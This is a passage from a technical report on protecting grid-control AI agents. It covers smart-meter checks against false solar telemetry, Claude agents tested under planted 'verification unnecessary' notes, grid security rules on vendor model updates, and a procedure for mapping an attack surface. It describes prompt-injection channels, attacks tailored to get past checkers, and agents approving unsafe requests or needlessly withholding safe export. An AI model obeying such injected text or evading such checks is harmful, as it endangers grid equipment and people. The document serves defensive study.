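Xia's checker reads the meters where it predicts the largest voltage rise. When it instead read the meters with the highest estimated voltage, unsafe approvals rose from 3.2% to 15%, because the attacker could lower the estimate where the voltage was dangerous and keep the checker from reading the meters there.

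Rejecting 22% of safe requests is a substantial drawback, although every safe request in the test was within 1% of the limit. A meter that reads 0.3% too high is enough to block a request that would actually end at 1.048. Without the trial step, the smart-meter check rejected 56% of the safe requests that would end within 0.25% of the limit but only 1% of those at least 0.75% below it. A utility could apply the check only to requests predicted to end close to the limit and send any it rejects to an operator.

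With more meters, the check approves fewer unsafe requests but rejects more safe ones. With one meter, the full check approved 19% of unsafe requests and rejected 11% of safe ones. With sixteen, it approved 0.2% and rejected 37%, because each extra reading is another chance for a meter error to cross the limit. More accurate meters reduce both kinds of mistake. When Xia reduced the fixed error from 0.5% to 0.1%, the share of unsafe requests approved by the check without the trial step fell from 4.0% to 1.4%, and the share of safe ones it rejected fell from 36% to 9%.

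The smart meters were also simulated, with immediate responses and normally distributed errors. Real meters can take minutes to return a reading, so the check suits a planned increase in solar export better than an emergency. It also relies on the attacker having no access to the metering system. A utility would lose much of the protection if its solar and smart-meter data passed through the same compromised server.

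The 3.1% figure is for an attack designed against the ordinary checker. Attacks tailored to each checker got 87% of unsafe requests past the full smart-meter check and 98% past two estimators that used the same readings. Xia then based the predicted rise on the utility's own export limits instead of the units' reported output, and the rates fell to 20% for the smart-meter check and 78% and 36% for the estimators.

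### Why the readings helped less inside the estimator

A utility might prefer to add the smart-meter readings to its state estimator, which already combines measurements from many sources. Xia compared this with using them in a direct check. Each checker was set to reject about 10% of safe requests in one half of the cases, then tested on the other half. Under attack, the direct check, without the trial step, approved 8.4% of unsafe requests, while the twin that relied on the estimate with the added readings approved 31.9%.

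The estimator looks for a compromise. The four smart-meter readings compete with solar readings of similar accuracy, and the solar readings have high leverage. In the typical case, the extra readings undid only 16% of the attacker's shift in the voltage at the metered points. Applied to the earlier example, this gives a predicted voltage of

$$1.033 + 0.16 \times (1.040 - 1.033) + 0.015 \approx 1.049$$

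which is still below the limit. The direct check would use the meter's 1.040 as it stands and reject the request.

Even with readings from 16 smart meters, the estimator approved about 15% of unsafe requests, roughly the same share as the direct check did with one meter.

Giving all the solar telemetry much less weight was more effective. When the estimator treated the typical solar error as 16 times larger than it was, unsafe approvals fell to 10.4%. The difference from the direct check's 8.4% could be due to chance. But this method requires the utility to decide in advance which channel to distrust, choose a weight and recalibrate the bad-data tests. To see why the direct check rejected a request, an engineer has to look at only one sum for each meter.

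The estimator has an advantage when only a few readings are false, because it can use the many correct ones. When the attacker controlled only the telemetry of the units making the request, the estimator with reduced solar weights approved 8 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than the direct check. So which design is better depends partly on how much of the telemetry a single attacker could control.

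The checkers' settings were meant to reject 10% of safe requests, but they rejected 15 to 18% in the second half of the cases. This weakens the comparison, though it affects all the checkers about equally. A utility that tuned such a checker on old data could also find that it blocks more safe requests than expected.

### Wrong phase records

Smart meters are a less independent check when the error is in the utility's records. Most distribution lines have three live wires, called phases, and a small solar unit usually connects to one of them. If the records list a unit on phase A but it is on phase B, the twin predicts a rise on A while the actual rise is on B. The checker may then read the wrong meters. It may also misinterpret the readings, because the meters' phase labels come from the same records.

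The first column of figures repeats the twin's earlier results with faulty records, for comparison with the smart-meter checks. Each figure is the percentage of unsafe requests approved when there was no false telemetry.

| Error in the records | Twin with bad-data detection | With smart-meter check | With smart-meter check and trial step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar unit listed on the wrong phase | 42 | 28 | 12 |
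| Line impedance 60% higher than recorded | 24 | 12 | 10 |
| Inverter's voltage control off but listed as on | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Voltage regulator setting reported one step too low | 14 | 1 | 1 |

The trial step helps most with phase errors because it measures how the real grid responds, but it still missed many of them. Near the limit, the checker could safely try only a quarter of the requested increase, and the resulting discrepancy was often less than twice the normal variation in the readings. A larger trial would show the error more clearly but might push the voltage too high.

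Smart meters were hardly better than solar telemetry when the records were wrong and there was no attacker. Under phase errors, a check that added the predicted rise to repeated solar readings still approved 29% of unsafe requests, compared with 28% for smart meters. The solar readings were true in this case, but both kinds of reading depended on the same faulty phase labels. So whether a second source is independent depends on what has gone wrong with the first.

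Phase errors are common in real records. Lee, Rehm and colleagues (2022), in *A Novel Power-Band based Data Segmentation Method*, studied 3,961 customers on 13 local networks in North Carolina. The utility's engineers checked suspicious labels in the field and confirmed that 191 were wrong, or 4.8% of the total. Six networks had no confirmed errors, while the largest had 80 among its 899 customers.

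In *From Imperfect Signals to Trustworthy Structure*, Li, Mai and colleagues (2025) worked with the Texas utility Oncor on three networks with more than 8,000 smart meters and found that the original records were about 80% accurate. This looks worse than the North Carolina result, but the two aren't directly comparable because the Texas figure also covers which transformer serves each customer. Causes of the errors included temporary connections made during storm repairs, manual data entry and databases that did not update together.

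Smart-meter histories can help correct these records before a checker relies on them. Voltages of customers on the same phase tend to rise and fall together. Lee and colleagues used this pattern to flag 248 labels, including the 191 confirmed errors. The method works best when customers use little power, because heavy use in one house lowers the voltage there and hides the shared pattern.

In dense areas, customers on different transformers can have almost identical voltage patterns. The Texas researchers therefore combined these patterns with customers' locations and the capacity of each transformer, which raised the accuracy to over 95%. Li, Mai and colleagues (2026) later reported in *Enabling Scalable Topology Inference in Distribution Systems via Constrained Multi-Source Inference* that the errors cluster in small areas. Their software rates how certain each connection is, so that a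 utility can send engineers to the doubtful ones first. Connections near solar units that an agent may control would be a sensible priority.

### Claude agents that could consult the meters

The results so far don't depend on who proposes the action. Xia next put language models in that role and expected false telemetry to make them fail in the same way as the ordinary checker. In November 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 each used seven software tools to handle a set of requests. They could run the state estimator, predict the effect of an action, read up to 12 smart meters, carry out one trial step, and approve, reduce, reject or escalate the request.

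The prediction was wrong. With no instruction to check the telemetry and no checker to stop them, the agents caused no violations in 174 unsafe requests under false data. A simple script that trusted the estimate carried out all 174. Across the tests without a checker, the models read smart meters in 89 to 100% of episodes. When the readings near the solar units were higher than the estimate, the models reduced the request, rejected it or passed it to a person. Liu and colleagues had hoped that experienced operators would provide much the same protection.

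The result is encouraging but narrow, because the 174 requests came from 29 grid situations, each tested with two versions of the attack on three models from one family. Xia also designed the tools, which labelled the source of each piece of data, making the independent readings easy to recognise. The attacker did not adapt to the agents' checks. An agent without access to smart meters would have had nothing to compare the estimate with.

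Xia repeated the test with a short note in the request that said verification was unnecessary and appeared to come from the company managing the solar units. Like text planted in a log, the note reached the model as part of the data for its task. It weakened the agents' habit of checking, and they approved three of 87 unsafe requests in full. Haiku approved two without reading a meter. Sonnet approved the third after reading 12 meters, all at the solar units and none where the twin predicted the largest rise. Opus approved none in full.

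Wrong phase records caused more trouble than false telemetry without the note. They led to violations in four of 23 unsafe requests with Haiku, one with Sonnet and none with Opus. With a written checking procedure in the prompt, the numbers were one, four and two, but these differences could all be due to chance. The written rules were simpler than the statistical tests in Xia's checker, and a script that followed the rules exactly let six of the 23 requests through.

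Xia then applied the full smart-meter check to the decisions the agents had made without the written procedure. The check would have prevented seven of their eight violations, including all three that followed the note. The remaining violation was a partial approval under a phase error, with a final voltage of 1.0524.

The agents' caution also made them less useful. With correct data and safe requests, they allowed only 68 to 76% of the additional solar export, mostly because they approved only part of a request. The trusting script with Xia's checker allowed 96%. Adding the checker to the agents lowered their share by at most another 4 percentage points. The agents' own trial steps also pushed the voltage over the limit in 7 of the 1,027 episodes with a trial, though by no more than 0.07%.

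Finally, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the checker as a tool and compared two rules on the same cases. The first let the agent decide whether to use the checker. Under the second, the grid carried out an approval only if the checker had accepted that exact action. All the cases with false telemetry also included the note about verification.

| Proposer | Use of the checker | Episodes with a check (%) | Violations in 164 unsafe requests | Safe export allowed (%) |
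|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Optional | 93 | 10 | 77 |
| Haiku | Required | 99.7 | 12 | 72 |
| Sonnet | Optional | 100 | 11 | 81 |
| Sonnet | Required | 100 | 14 | 79 |
| Script that never checks | Optional | 0 | 72 | 97 |
| Script that never checks | Required | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Requiring the check did not reduce the agents' violations, and the small increases could be due to chance. The agents already used the checker almost every time, so nearly all the violations were actions the checker had wrongly accepted. Most involved phase errors and a quarter-size trial step. A utility would have to improve the records or the checker to reduce these violations, since stricter rules for the agent would change little.

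When checking was optional, the script caused 72 violations, including one for each of the 52 unsafe requests under false telemetry. When checking was required, nothing the script approved reached the grid. The requirement matters even for a careful agent, because an attacker's note, a software update or a change of model could make it behave more like the script, and a utility might not notice until after a violation.

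## Vendor model updates under grid security rules

A utility decides when to replace a language model that it runs on its own computers, but if a vendor hosts the model, the vendor decides. The utility's software sends text to the vendor's servers and gets text back, and the vendor can replace the model overnight without changing the address.

Suppose a utility uses a hosted assistant to check requests to take equipment out of service. In spring, the utility's engineers plant false approvals in 100 test requests, and the assistant ignores all but two. In autumn, the vendor switches to a cheaper model that scores higher on general benchmarks but accepts a third of the false approvals. The assistant now gives different advice, although no file, setting or password on the utility's machines has changed.

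The example is invented but plausible. Shah's tests showed that models can react very differently to the same attack, so test results for one version are weak evidence of how the next will react. An attacker can benefit from an update without interfering with it, though a vendor could also unknowingly supply a model with a backdoor.

### Which assistants the standards cover

The main security rules for the North American grid are the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and in the US they become binding once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. They protect the bulk electric system, which is roughly the larger power plants and the transmission lines at 100 kilovolts and above.

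Under CIP-002, utilities identify the computer systems this grid depends on and rate them as high, medium or low impact. Under NERC's glossary, a device counts only if its failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. An agent that sends switching commands would clearly qualify. The assistant in the example probably wouldn't, because the outages it reviews are days away. Most CIP rules would then not apply to it, however often the vendor replaced the model.

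An assistant that sorts security alerts may fall under CIP-010, the standard on configuration changes, which covers high- and medium-impact systems and some of the systems that support them. NERC's *CIP-010-5* (2024) gives log monitoring and alerting systems as an example of these supporting systems.

Local grids are mostly exempt because CIP-010 covers a distribution company only for certain equipment, such as automatic schemes that can disconnect 300 MW or more of load. Most solar plants count as part of the bulk system only if they total more than 75 megavolt-amperes at one high-voltage connection, according to *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, a summary by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber. The solar units in Xia's experiment were far smaller, so an agent controlling them would probably have been outside these rules. Georgoulis's *CIP Roadmap* reports that NERC found in a January 2026 review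 that the grid increasingly depends on low-impact systems, including some smaller solar and wind plants.

An assistant outside these categories may still hold confidential details of systems inside them. Mejia, in *Grid Transformation*, names CIP-011 and CIP-004 as the standards that apply when a utility keeps such information in the cloud. They control who can access the information, which may not change when one model replaces another on the same servers. FERC staff now consider access when they examine AI tools. According to Ampyx Cyber's summary of their October 2026 report on a year of audits, they found that AI tools were increasingly embedded in networks under CIP, and that utilities generally had the tools under control but handled the tools' access in different ways.

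### What the configuration record contains

Now suppose the assistant does belong to a covered system. The current standard, CIP-010-4, requires the utility to keep a baseline configuration with five items:

1. the operating system or firmware, with its version
2. commercial or open-source software that the utility has installed, with its version
3. custom software
4. open network ports
5. security patches

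When any of the five baseline items changes, the utility has to authorise the change, check that its security controls still work and update the baseline within 30 days. For high-impact systems, it must also test the change first where that is technically feasible. If the utility ran the model on its own server, the model would presumably count as installed software, and replacing it would trigger these requirements. Replacing a hosted model changes none of the five items, so the utility doesn't have to authorise the change or update the baseline.

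The revised standard, CIP-010-5, comes closer to covering vendor model updates. It drops the baseline and requires utilities to authorise changes that "alter the behavior of one or more cyber security controls" and to verify that those controls still work. This covers only controls that meet the requirements on network perimeters (CIP-005) and system security (CIP-007), which don't include advice on outages. A model that sorts security alerts might count as one, since NERC lists the configuration of security alerting among its examples.

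The wording also lets each utility define which changes count, so a cautious utility could include model replacements. It would still need advance notice of them, because it can't authorise a change it learns about only afterwards.

FERC approved CIP-010-5 and ten other revised standards in March 2026. They take effect on 1 July 2028, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026), although utilities may adopt them earlier. The revision is mainly about virtualization, in which one physical computer runs several simulated ones. The equipment maker GE Vernova asked FERC to address cloud services too, but FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) declined to consider the request as outside the scope of the proceeding.

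### What the vendor has to disclose

CIP-013 requires utilities to have a plan for supply-chain risks in the products they buy for covered systems. Texas RE's *Supply Chain Risk Management*, a regional regulator's presentation, lists what the plan must address. Vendors should report incidents and known vulnerabilities in their products, help coordinate the response, and give notice when one of their staff should no longer have access. The plan must also cover controls on the vendor's remote access and checks that software and patches are authentic.

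None of these requirements covers a routine model replacement. The vendor has no incident or known vulnerability to report. An early draft of NERC's *CIP-013-2* (2020) applies the authenticity check to software that the vendor provides for use in the covered system, but a hosted model stays on the vendor's servers. Even if the vendor delivered the model, the check would show only that it came from the vendor.

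A utility can ask for more in its contract with a vendor, but CIP-010-4 limits how far regulators can require this. The standard's software verification requirement doesn't oblige a utility to renegotiate existing contracts, and it doesn't cover whether a vendor keeps to the contract.

### What network monitoring would detect

CIP-015-1, the newest of these standards, requires utilities to monitor connections, devices and communications inside the electronic security perimeter, the protected boundary around high-impact systems and those medium-impact systems that outside networks can reach. Utilities must also have a way to detect unusual activity and decide what to do about it.

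CIP-015-1 and CIP-010-4 both involve a "baseline", but *A Tale of Two Baselines* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 2025) warns that the word means something different in each. In network monitoring, it means a picture of normal traffic. The table shows how four changes would probably affect each baseline, assuming the assistant's software runs inside the perimeter.

| Change | Configuration baseline (CIP-010-4) | Traffic baseline (CIP-015-1) |
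|---|---|---|
| Utility installs a new model on its own server | Changes | May not change |
| Vendor replaces the hosted model at the same address | No change | Probably no change |
| Vendor moves the service to a new address | Probably no change | New connection |
| New model requests far more data from the utility's servers | No change | Unusual volume |

In the second row, which is the case in question, encrypted requests go to the same destination as before, and the replies may be slightly longer or faster. A monitor that examines traffic patterns has no basis for flagging a reply of "approve" where the old model would have returned "check with the shift manager".

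NERC's *CIP-015-1* requires utilities to keep data only on activity they judged anomalous, and only until they have dealt with it. If the traffic looked normal, an investigator may later find no record of what the model received or answered.

Most utilities don't yet have to comply with CIP-015-1. MRO's *Reliability Standard CIP-015-1 and the Internal Network Security Monitoring (INSM) Journey* describes two enforcement dates, depending on the type of system, and IESO's *Standards/Directories Enforcement Dates* (2026) gives 1 October 2028 for Ontario. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard CIP-015-2* (2025) explains that the successor standard extends monitoring to supporting systems, such as those that control access. This extension could cover an assistant that sorts security alerts, but the requirement would still be to monitor network traffic.

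### Advice from CISA and its partners

The most detailed official advice on this subject is guidance on AI in operational technology, meaning computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK published it in December 2025. Its disclaimer states that the guidance imposes no requirements.

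CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Safety here means protecting people and property from physical harm. The reasons given are that AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and that language models can make up plausible but false answers. The guidance places language models mainly in business networks, working on data exported from the control network, with conventional predictive models expected to do most of the work closer to the equipment.

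The agencies distinguish between systems that advise and systems that act. A utility can put an advisory system's recommendations through its normal change process. Problems with a system that directly affects control can escalate before an operator notices, so the agencies recommend limiting active control without a person in the loop. They also want a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation if the AI fails.

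The agencies prefer designs in which the control network pushes the data the model needs out to it, and the model has no standing connection back in. This would stop a hijacked or badly updated model from sending commands directly. An instruction in an exported log could still reach the model, and an operator could still act on the model's bad advice by entering a command by hand.

Several recommendations apply when a vendor replaces a model. Utilities should find out where a vendor's models run, make sure they can switch AI features off, and log the AI's inputs and outputs. They should also set operating limits that reveal model changes affecting safety or performance. Vendors should tell customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. That goes further than the duty to disclose vulnerabilities under CIP-013, but it still depends on the vendor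 noticing the problem. In the example, the vendor may never have tested the new model on false outage approvals.

### The Energy Department and the EU

The US Energy Department's April 2024 assessment of AI in energy infrastructure divided the risks into four groups: unintended failures, attacks on AI systems, hostile uses of AI, and compromise of the AI supply chain. An ordinary vendor update is hard to place in any of these groups because the change is deliberate and legitimate but can make a later attack easier.

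The EU's AI Act is binding and comes closer to regulating the update itself. It classes AI as high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component in the supply of electricity. A model that summarises reports would not normally qualify, but one that protects equipment or people from dangerous operating conditions might. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and guard against manipulated inputs and poisoned data. Utilities that use these systems must monitor their operation and assign competent people to oversee them.

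The Act also requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", such as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects whether the system still complies. Replacing the underlying model could qualify, though a provider that planned for replacements in its original assessment might not need a new assessment.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a utility buying such a system should check which date is in force.

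### Existing rules or new ones

A good reason to work with the existing standards is that changing them takes years. The formal request that led to CIP-010-5 dates from March 2016, and the standard takes effect in July 2028. A rule about language models that took as long would apply to products no longer in use. Access control and change management also don't depend on a particular technology, and auditors are already applying the access rules to AI tools.

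A contributor to Energy Central objects to a suggestion that CIP-004, which covers background checks and training for staff, should treat AI agents like qualified employees. The contributor argues that nobody can fully audit a language model or be sure that a fault has been permanently fixed, so an agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the bulk grid. This position would still allow advisory tools, where an unnoticed model change is most likely to escape the current standards.

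The case for new rules is that complying with the existing ones would not reveal the change. The utility in the example could pass an audit on every standard discussed here while its assistant accepted a third of the false approvals. CIP also deals with each utility's systems separately, but a vendor may supply the same model to many utilities, so one replacement could weaken all their assistants on the same day.

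NERC is considering a larger reform, a "100-series" of standards that would set security objectives and rely less on lists of hardware, largely because utilities are moving to cloud services, according to Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026). One objective could be that a tool still resists the attacks it resisted when the utility approved it, though the proposal as Morgan Lewis describes it does not include this.

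Requiring vendors to give notice before they replace a model is a smaller change that could close much of the gap sooner. The requirement would fit in the supply-chain rules, which FERC has already ordered NERC to revise within 18 months of the order taking effect. Until that requirement exists, a utility can negotiate for notice, along with the right to stay on the old version while it tests the new one.

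Regular testing provides some protection if the vendor gives no notice. Suppose the old model never obeyed an injected instruction and the new one does so 10% of the time. If the utility sends 30 independent test cases every night, the chance that at least one exposes the change on the first night is

$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 96\%$$

If the new model obeys only 1% of the time, the chance falls to 26%, and the utility would need about 300 cases to reach 95%. The cases also have to resemble the attacks the new model is weak against. By the time a nightly test fails, operators may have been using the new model's advice for most of a day.

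## How to map the attack surface of an installation

Before a utility can test its assistant after every model update, it has to decide which attacks to test. It can start with the channels that people other than its own operators can write to, because each of the published experiments used one. In the table below, "use" means the material reaches the model while it is working, rather than during training or through a search of stored documents.

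| Channel | Who can write to it | Text or numbers | When it enters | What the output could do | Main result | Safeguard that worked best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public messages (Li and colleagues) | Anyone who can alter a message | Text | Use | Label an incident | All five models missed every incident when told to answer no | None tested; markers and explicit rules worked in a similar test |
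| IT logs (Pasquini and colleagues) | Any visitor to a public website | Text | Use | Recommend or make a repair | 90% of attacks succeeded | Replacing outsiders' text with labels |
| Data sheets and similar documents (Watson and colleagues) | Suppliers | Text | Use | Fill in a record | 57% succeeded from inside the document | None tested |
| Document store | Anyone who can add a document | Text | Retrieval | Answer a question | The strongest passages produced 89–97% false answers | Filtering, with some loss of accuracy |
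| Tool descriptions (Huang and colleagues) | Whoever runs the tool server | Text | Use | Call other tools | All four attacks succeeded on one client, none fully on five others | Refusal by the model |
| Solar forecasts | Someone with access to training data and live readings | Numbers | Training, then use | Set the day's schedule | Excess operating cost rose from 1.3% to 18.5% | None of the detectors tested |
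| Control room messages (*NRT-Bench*) | Outsiders, impostors, suppliers, a hijacked agent | Text | Use | Operate a simulated plant | 8.7–12.1% of replayed sessions ended in a lost safety function | None that worked for both models |
| Work orders and notes (Rafy) | Staff, contractors, suppliers | Text | Use | Propose a grid command | 421 unsafe commands in 500 trials, from a program standing in for a misled model | Network twin, if its data were correct |
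| Solar telemetry (Xia) | Whoever controls the solar company's server | Numbers | Use | Raise a solar export limit | The twin approved 95% of unsafe requests | Smart-meter check: 3.1% approved, or 20% under an adapted attack |
| Hosted model update | The model's vendor | Neither | Whenever the vendor chooses | Anything the old model could do | No measurement | Notice and repeated tests, both unmeasured |

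The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the channels. The 90% for logs is a share of trials on demonstration websites, while the 95% for solar telemetry is a share of unsafe requests close to a voltage limit. The attacks also required very different access, since the log attacker needed only a web browser and the telemetry attacker needed control of every solar unit's readings.

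The last column shows that the safeguards that did best depended on something the attacker couldn't change, such as readings from separate meters. The network twin failed when its own data were wrong. A map of an installation's attack surface therefore has to cover the data the safeguards use as well as the data the model reads.

### The procedure

1. List every input to the model and everyone who can write to it.
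2. List every output and what happens once the model has produced it.
3. Trace every path from an input to an output.
4. Write down each check on a path and the evidence the check uses.
5. Mark the paths where one attacker could reach both the model and the check.
6. Rank the marked paths by physical consequence and ease of access.
7. Test them in that order, and repeat the exercise after any change to the model, its data, its tools or the checks.

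Inputs are best listed field by field. One line of an alarm log may hold a timestamp from the utility's software and a remark typed by a contractor, and only the remark can carry an instruction. Manivannan and Alharthi propose the same division for cloud logs. A field's writers include everyone who can alter its data on the way to the model. For a solar reading, that could mean the homeowner, the inverter's manufacturer and the company that hosts the manufacturer's servers.

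What an output should be allowed to do can depend on conditions. In *NRT-Bench*, the same action on safety equipment needs a higher level of authority in an emergency than in normal operation. Raising a solar export limit is harmless under heavy cloud but risky at noon in June. The list should also include what happens if an output never arrives, since an attacker may find it easier to stall an assistant than to mislead it. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a search for flaws that let an attacker exhaust an agent's resources. The search found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of 20 popular open-source agents.

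Attack paths often run through stored text. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies and objects to threat lists that sort attacks by a single property, such as the component attacked. In its example, hostile text arrives through a tool, distorts the agent's reasoning, stays in its memory and later causes an unauthorised action. A list sorted by component would split that attack into several entries and lose the connection between them.

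Labeling a check "power flow" doesn't give enough detail about the evidence behind it. To calculate the flows for a given hour, Mylonas and colleagues' Greek grid assistant divides the measured total load equally among all the loads in its network model. That may be good enough for a research prototype, but the calculation can't reveal an overload caused by unusually high demand in one town. An operator who saw only "checked by power flow" couldn't know about this limitation.

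### Fifteen paths at a small utility

Fernhill Electric is a fictional local utility with a few thousand rooftop solar units. It pays a vendor for a hosted language model that writes a summary at the end of each shift, recommends switching steps and sets the limit on how much power the solar units may export.

| Input | Contents | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer messages | Text | Anyone with an email address |
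| Alarm logs with notes | Fixed codes and free text | Staff and contractors |
| Vendor manuals | Text, ratings and settings | Equipment suppliers |
| Solar telemetry | Numbers | The solar company, or an intruder on its server |
| Hosted model updates | A new model | The model's vendor |

Solar owners can name their units, but Fernhill's software replaces the names with identification numbers, so this channel carries no free text.

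| Output | What happens next | Check | Evidence the check uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift summary | The next shift reads it, and the software adds it to the model's input for the other two jobs | The same model, called again, compares the summary with its sources | The same sources |
| Switching recommendation | An operator decides and enters any commands | Network twin, then the operator | State estimate and equipment records |
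| Solar export limit | A command tool sends it to the solar units | Network twin with bad-data detection | State estimate and equipment records |

The state estimate includes the solar telemetry. Fernhill's engineers copied the line ratings and inverter settings in the equipment records from the vendors' manuals years ago, and those records are still updated from new manuals.

Five inputs and three outputs give 15 possible paths, and all of them exist at Fernhill. In the next table, "marked" means that whoever controls the input can also influence the check.

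| Input | Shift summary | Switching recommendation | Solar export limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer messages | Direct, marked | Through the summary | Through the summary |
| Alarm logs with notes | Direct, marked | Direct | Through the summary |
| Vendor manuals | Direct, marked | Direct, marked | Direct, marked |
| Solar telemetry | Direct, marked | Direct, marked | Direct, marked |
| Hosted model updates | Direct, marked | Direct | Direct |

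**The summary.** All five paths to the summary are marked, because the reviewer is the same model as the writer and reads the same material. A customer's message could present a report of a sparking pole as already dealt with. A note in the alarm log could do the same for an alarm, and a manual could describe a serious alarm code as routine. False telemetry would make the solar totals wrong, and an update could make the writer and the reviewer more error-prone at the same time. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) warns that model-based checkers often fail for the same reasons as the work they check. It cites a setting where elaborately written wrong answers raised a judge's confident errors from 1.5% to 7.9%. Correct figures in a summary may also make a false sentence in it more believable, a danger that Manivannan and Alharthi point out for incident reports.

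**Switching.** A false rating in a manual could mislead the model and, through the equipment records, the twin. False solar telemetry could also mislead both, although switching on Fernhill's main lines depends more on SCADA meters. The other three paths (emails, contractors' notes and new models) are unmarked because they cannot change the twin's data. But the twin checks only electrical limits. Suppose somebody posing as a contractor writes in to report that a repair crew has left a site. The summary repeats this as fact, and the model recommends switching the line back on. The twin's checks would not catch the error, because it has no data on where people are. Fernhill's rule that the crew leader must confirm by radio that everyone is clear protects the crew. The map should include that check, and the assistant's summary should not replace it.

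The software sets the **export limit** without human involvement. False solar telemetry reaches both the model and the twin, as in Xia's experiment, and so does a manual with the wrong inverter settings. An instruction that arrives through the summary, or a new model that behaves badly, could still lead to a dangerous proposed limit, but the twin would have the correct data to reject it. The twin would not reject a limit that was needlessly low, so these two paths could still cost solar owners money.

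### Ranking and testing the paths

Nine of the 15 paths are marked. Fernhill ranks them first by what could happen to the grid, then by how easily an attacker could get access.

| Priority | Path | Worst likely result | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solar telemetry to export limit | Voltage above the limit, with no person involved | Control of the solar company's server |
| 2 | Manuals to export limit | The same | A false setting in a supplier's document |
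| 3 | Manuals to switching | An overloaded line, if the operator agrees | A false rating in a supplier's document |
| 4 | Solar telemetry to switching | The same | Control of the solar company's server |
| 5 | Customer messages to summary | A missed hazard | An email |
| 6–9 | Other inputs to summary | A missed hazard | A supplier's document, a server, a vendor or a staff account |

Ranking telemetry above manuals is a judgement. In Xia's simulations, false telemetry got far more unsafe requests past the twin than a wrong inverter setting did. But an attacker may find it easier to plant a false document than to take control of a server, which would put manuals first. Xia's results come from another network, so Fernhill should use them only to break a tie like this one.

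Each path needs its own test, even when several start from the same input. When Watson and colleagues planted instructions for models to leave something out, the instructions worked 78% of the time in inspection reports and 27% in maintenance work orders. A good result for Fernhill's switching recommendations would therefore be weak evidence that its summaries are safe.

*AgentCheck* (2026) presents software for this kind of test on agents that use MCP. The tester changes one tool's response, and the software finds the first step at which the agent's behaviour differs from a normal run. The agent passes or fails based on its actions, for instance whether it repeated a false claim or made an unsafe call. The tester can then add a safeguard and rerun the same fault. For its first priority, Fernhill would also have to feed the false readings to a copy of the state estimator, because changing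 only the agent's input would leave the twin with correct data and make the check look better than it is.

A clean result has limits as well, because a small set of tests can easily miss a rare failure.

### Removing the command tool

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access its job requires. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, arranges the options in levels. At the lowest level, an assistant can only read and summarise. Above it, in order, are an analyst that runs diagnostic queries, an agent that proposes changes and makes approved ones, and a system that continuously detects and fixes problems. Under the survey's design template, each higher level requires more evidence, stricter checks and a tested way to undo a change. The survey does not test these requirements as a whole.

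Fernhill uses one model for several jobs, which give it different levels of control. It only reads data when it writes the summary, but it has close to the highest level of control when it sets export limits. If Fernhill removes the command tool, the model recommends a limit and an operator enters it. An injected sentence can then no longer change the limits on hundreds of solar units while nobody is watching.

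The map still has 15 paths and nine marks, though. An operator who wonders whether a higher limit is safe will check the state estimate and the twin's result, and both are still based on the false telemetry. Removing the tool gives the operator a chance to notice something odd but no better data to judge it by, and the twin's wrong approval may be as easy to miss as the false green ticks in the Halden studies.

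A possible compromise is a narrower tool that can only lower export limits, so it can't push the voltage too high. However, a sudden large cut would force Fernhill to import more power and might overload the transformer that brings it in, so the tool would also need a limit on how much it can change at once. Ordinary software has to enforce both restrictions.

The attack surface also depends on which commands a tool offers. Of the 461 commands that Rafy's twin rejected, 231 would have opened a line, 165 would have changed a generator's output and 65 would have disconnected load. An agent with no command for opening lines could not have proposed any of the 231. Removing commands the job doesn't need is therefore worthwhile, but it doesn't replace the twin, because an attacker would presumably have turned to one of the other two commands.

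Fernhill could also stop adding the shift summary to the model's input for the other two jobs, and this may be its easiest improvement. Customer messages would then no longer reach switching or export limits, and notes in the alarm log would no longer reach export limits. The model would lose some useful background, such as which crews are at work, but the software could supply that from the outage system in fixed fields.

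### Adding smart-meter readings

Smart meters address the problem that remains after the tool is removed. Fernhill could keep the command tool but have the checker read the voltage at four smart meters before it approves a higher limit. An intruder on the solar company's server can't change those readings, so the path from solar telemetry to the export limit would no longer be marked.

It loses the mark only if the rest of the calculation is also independent. In the first version of Xia's check, the predicted voltage rise still depended on the solar telemetry, so false telemetry could corrupt the prediction. Suppose a solar unit can produce 100 kW and is limited to 20 kW, and a request would raise the limit by 60 kW, to 80 kW. The attacker makes the unit report an output of 80 kW instead of the true 20 kW.

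| Starting point for the prediction | Calculation | Predicted increase |
|---|---|---|
| Reported output | 80 + 60 = 140 kW, cut to the unit's maximum of 100 kW | 20 kW |
| Limit set by the utility | 20 + 60 = 80 kW | 60 kW |

With the false starting point, the checker predicts only a third of the real increase in output, and so far too small a rise in voltage. Testing a quarter of the request first wouldn't expose the error, because an extra 15 kW would take the reported output to 95 kW, still below the maximum, and the predicted and actual increases would match. The attacks tailored to Xia's check used this method and succeeded 87% of the time. Starting the calculation from the utility's own limits blocked it. An entry on Fernhill's map that read "checked against smart meters" would not have shown this weakness, so the entry has to list every number in the calculation and its source.

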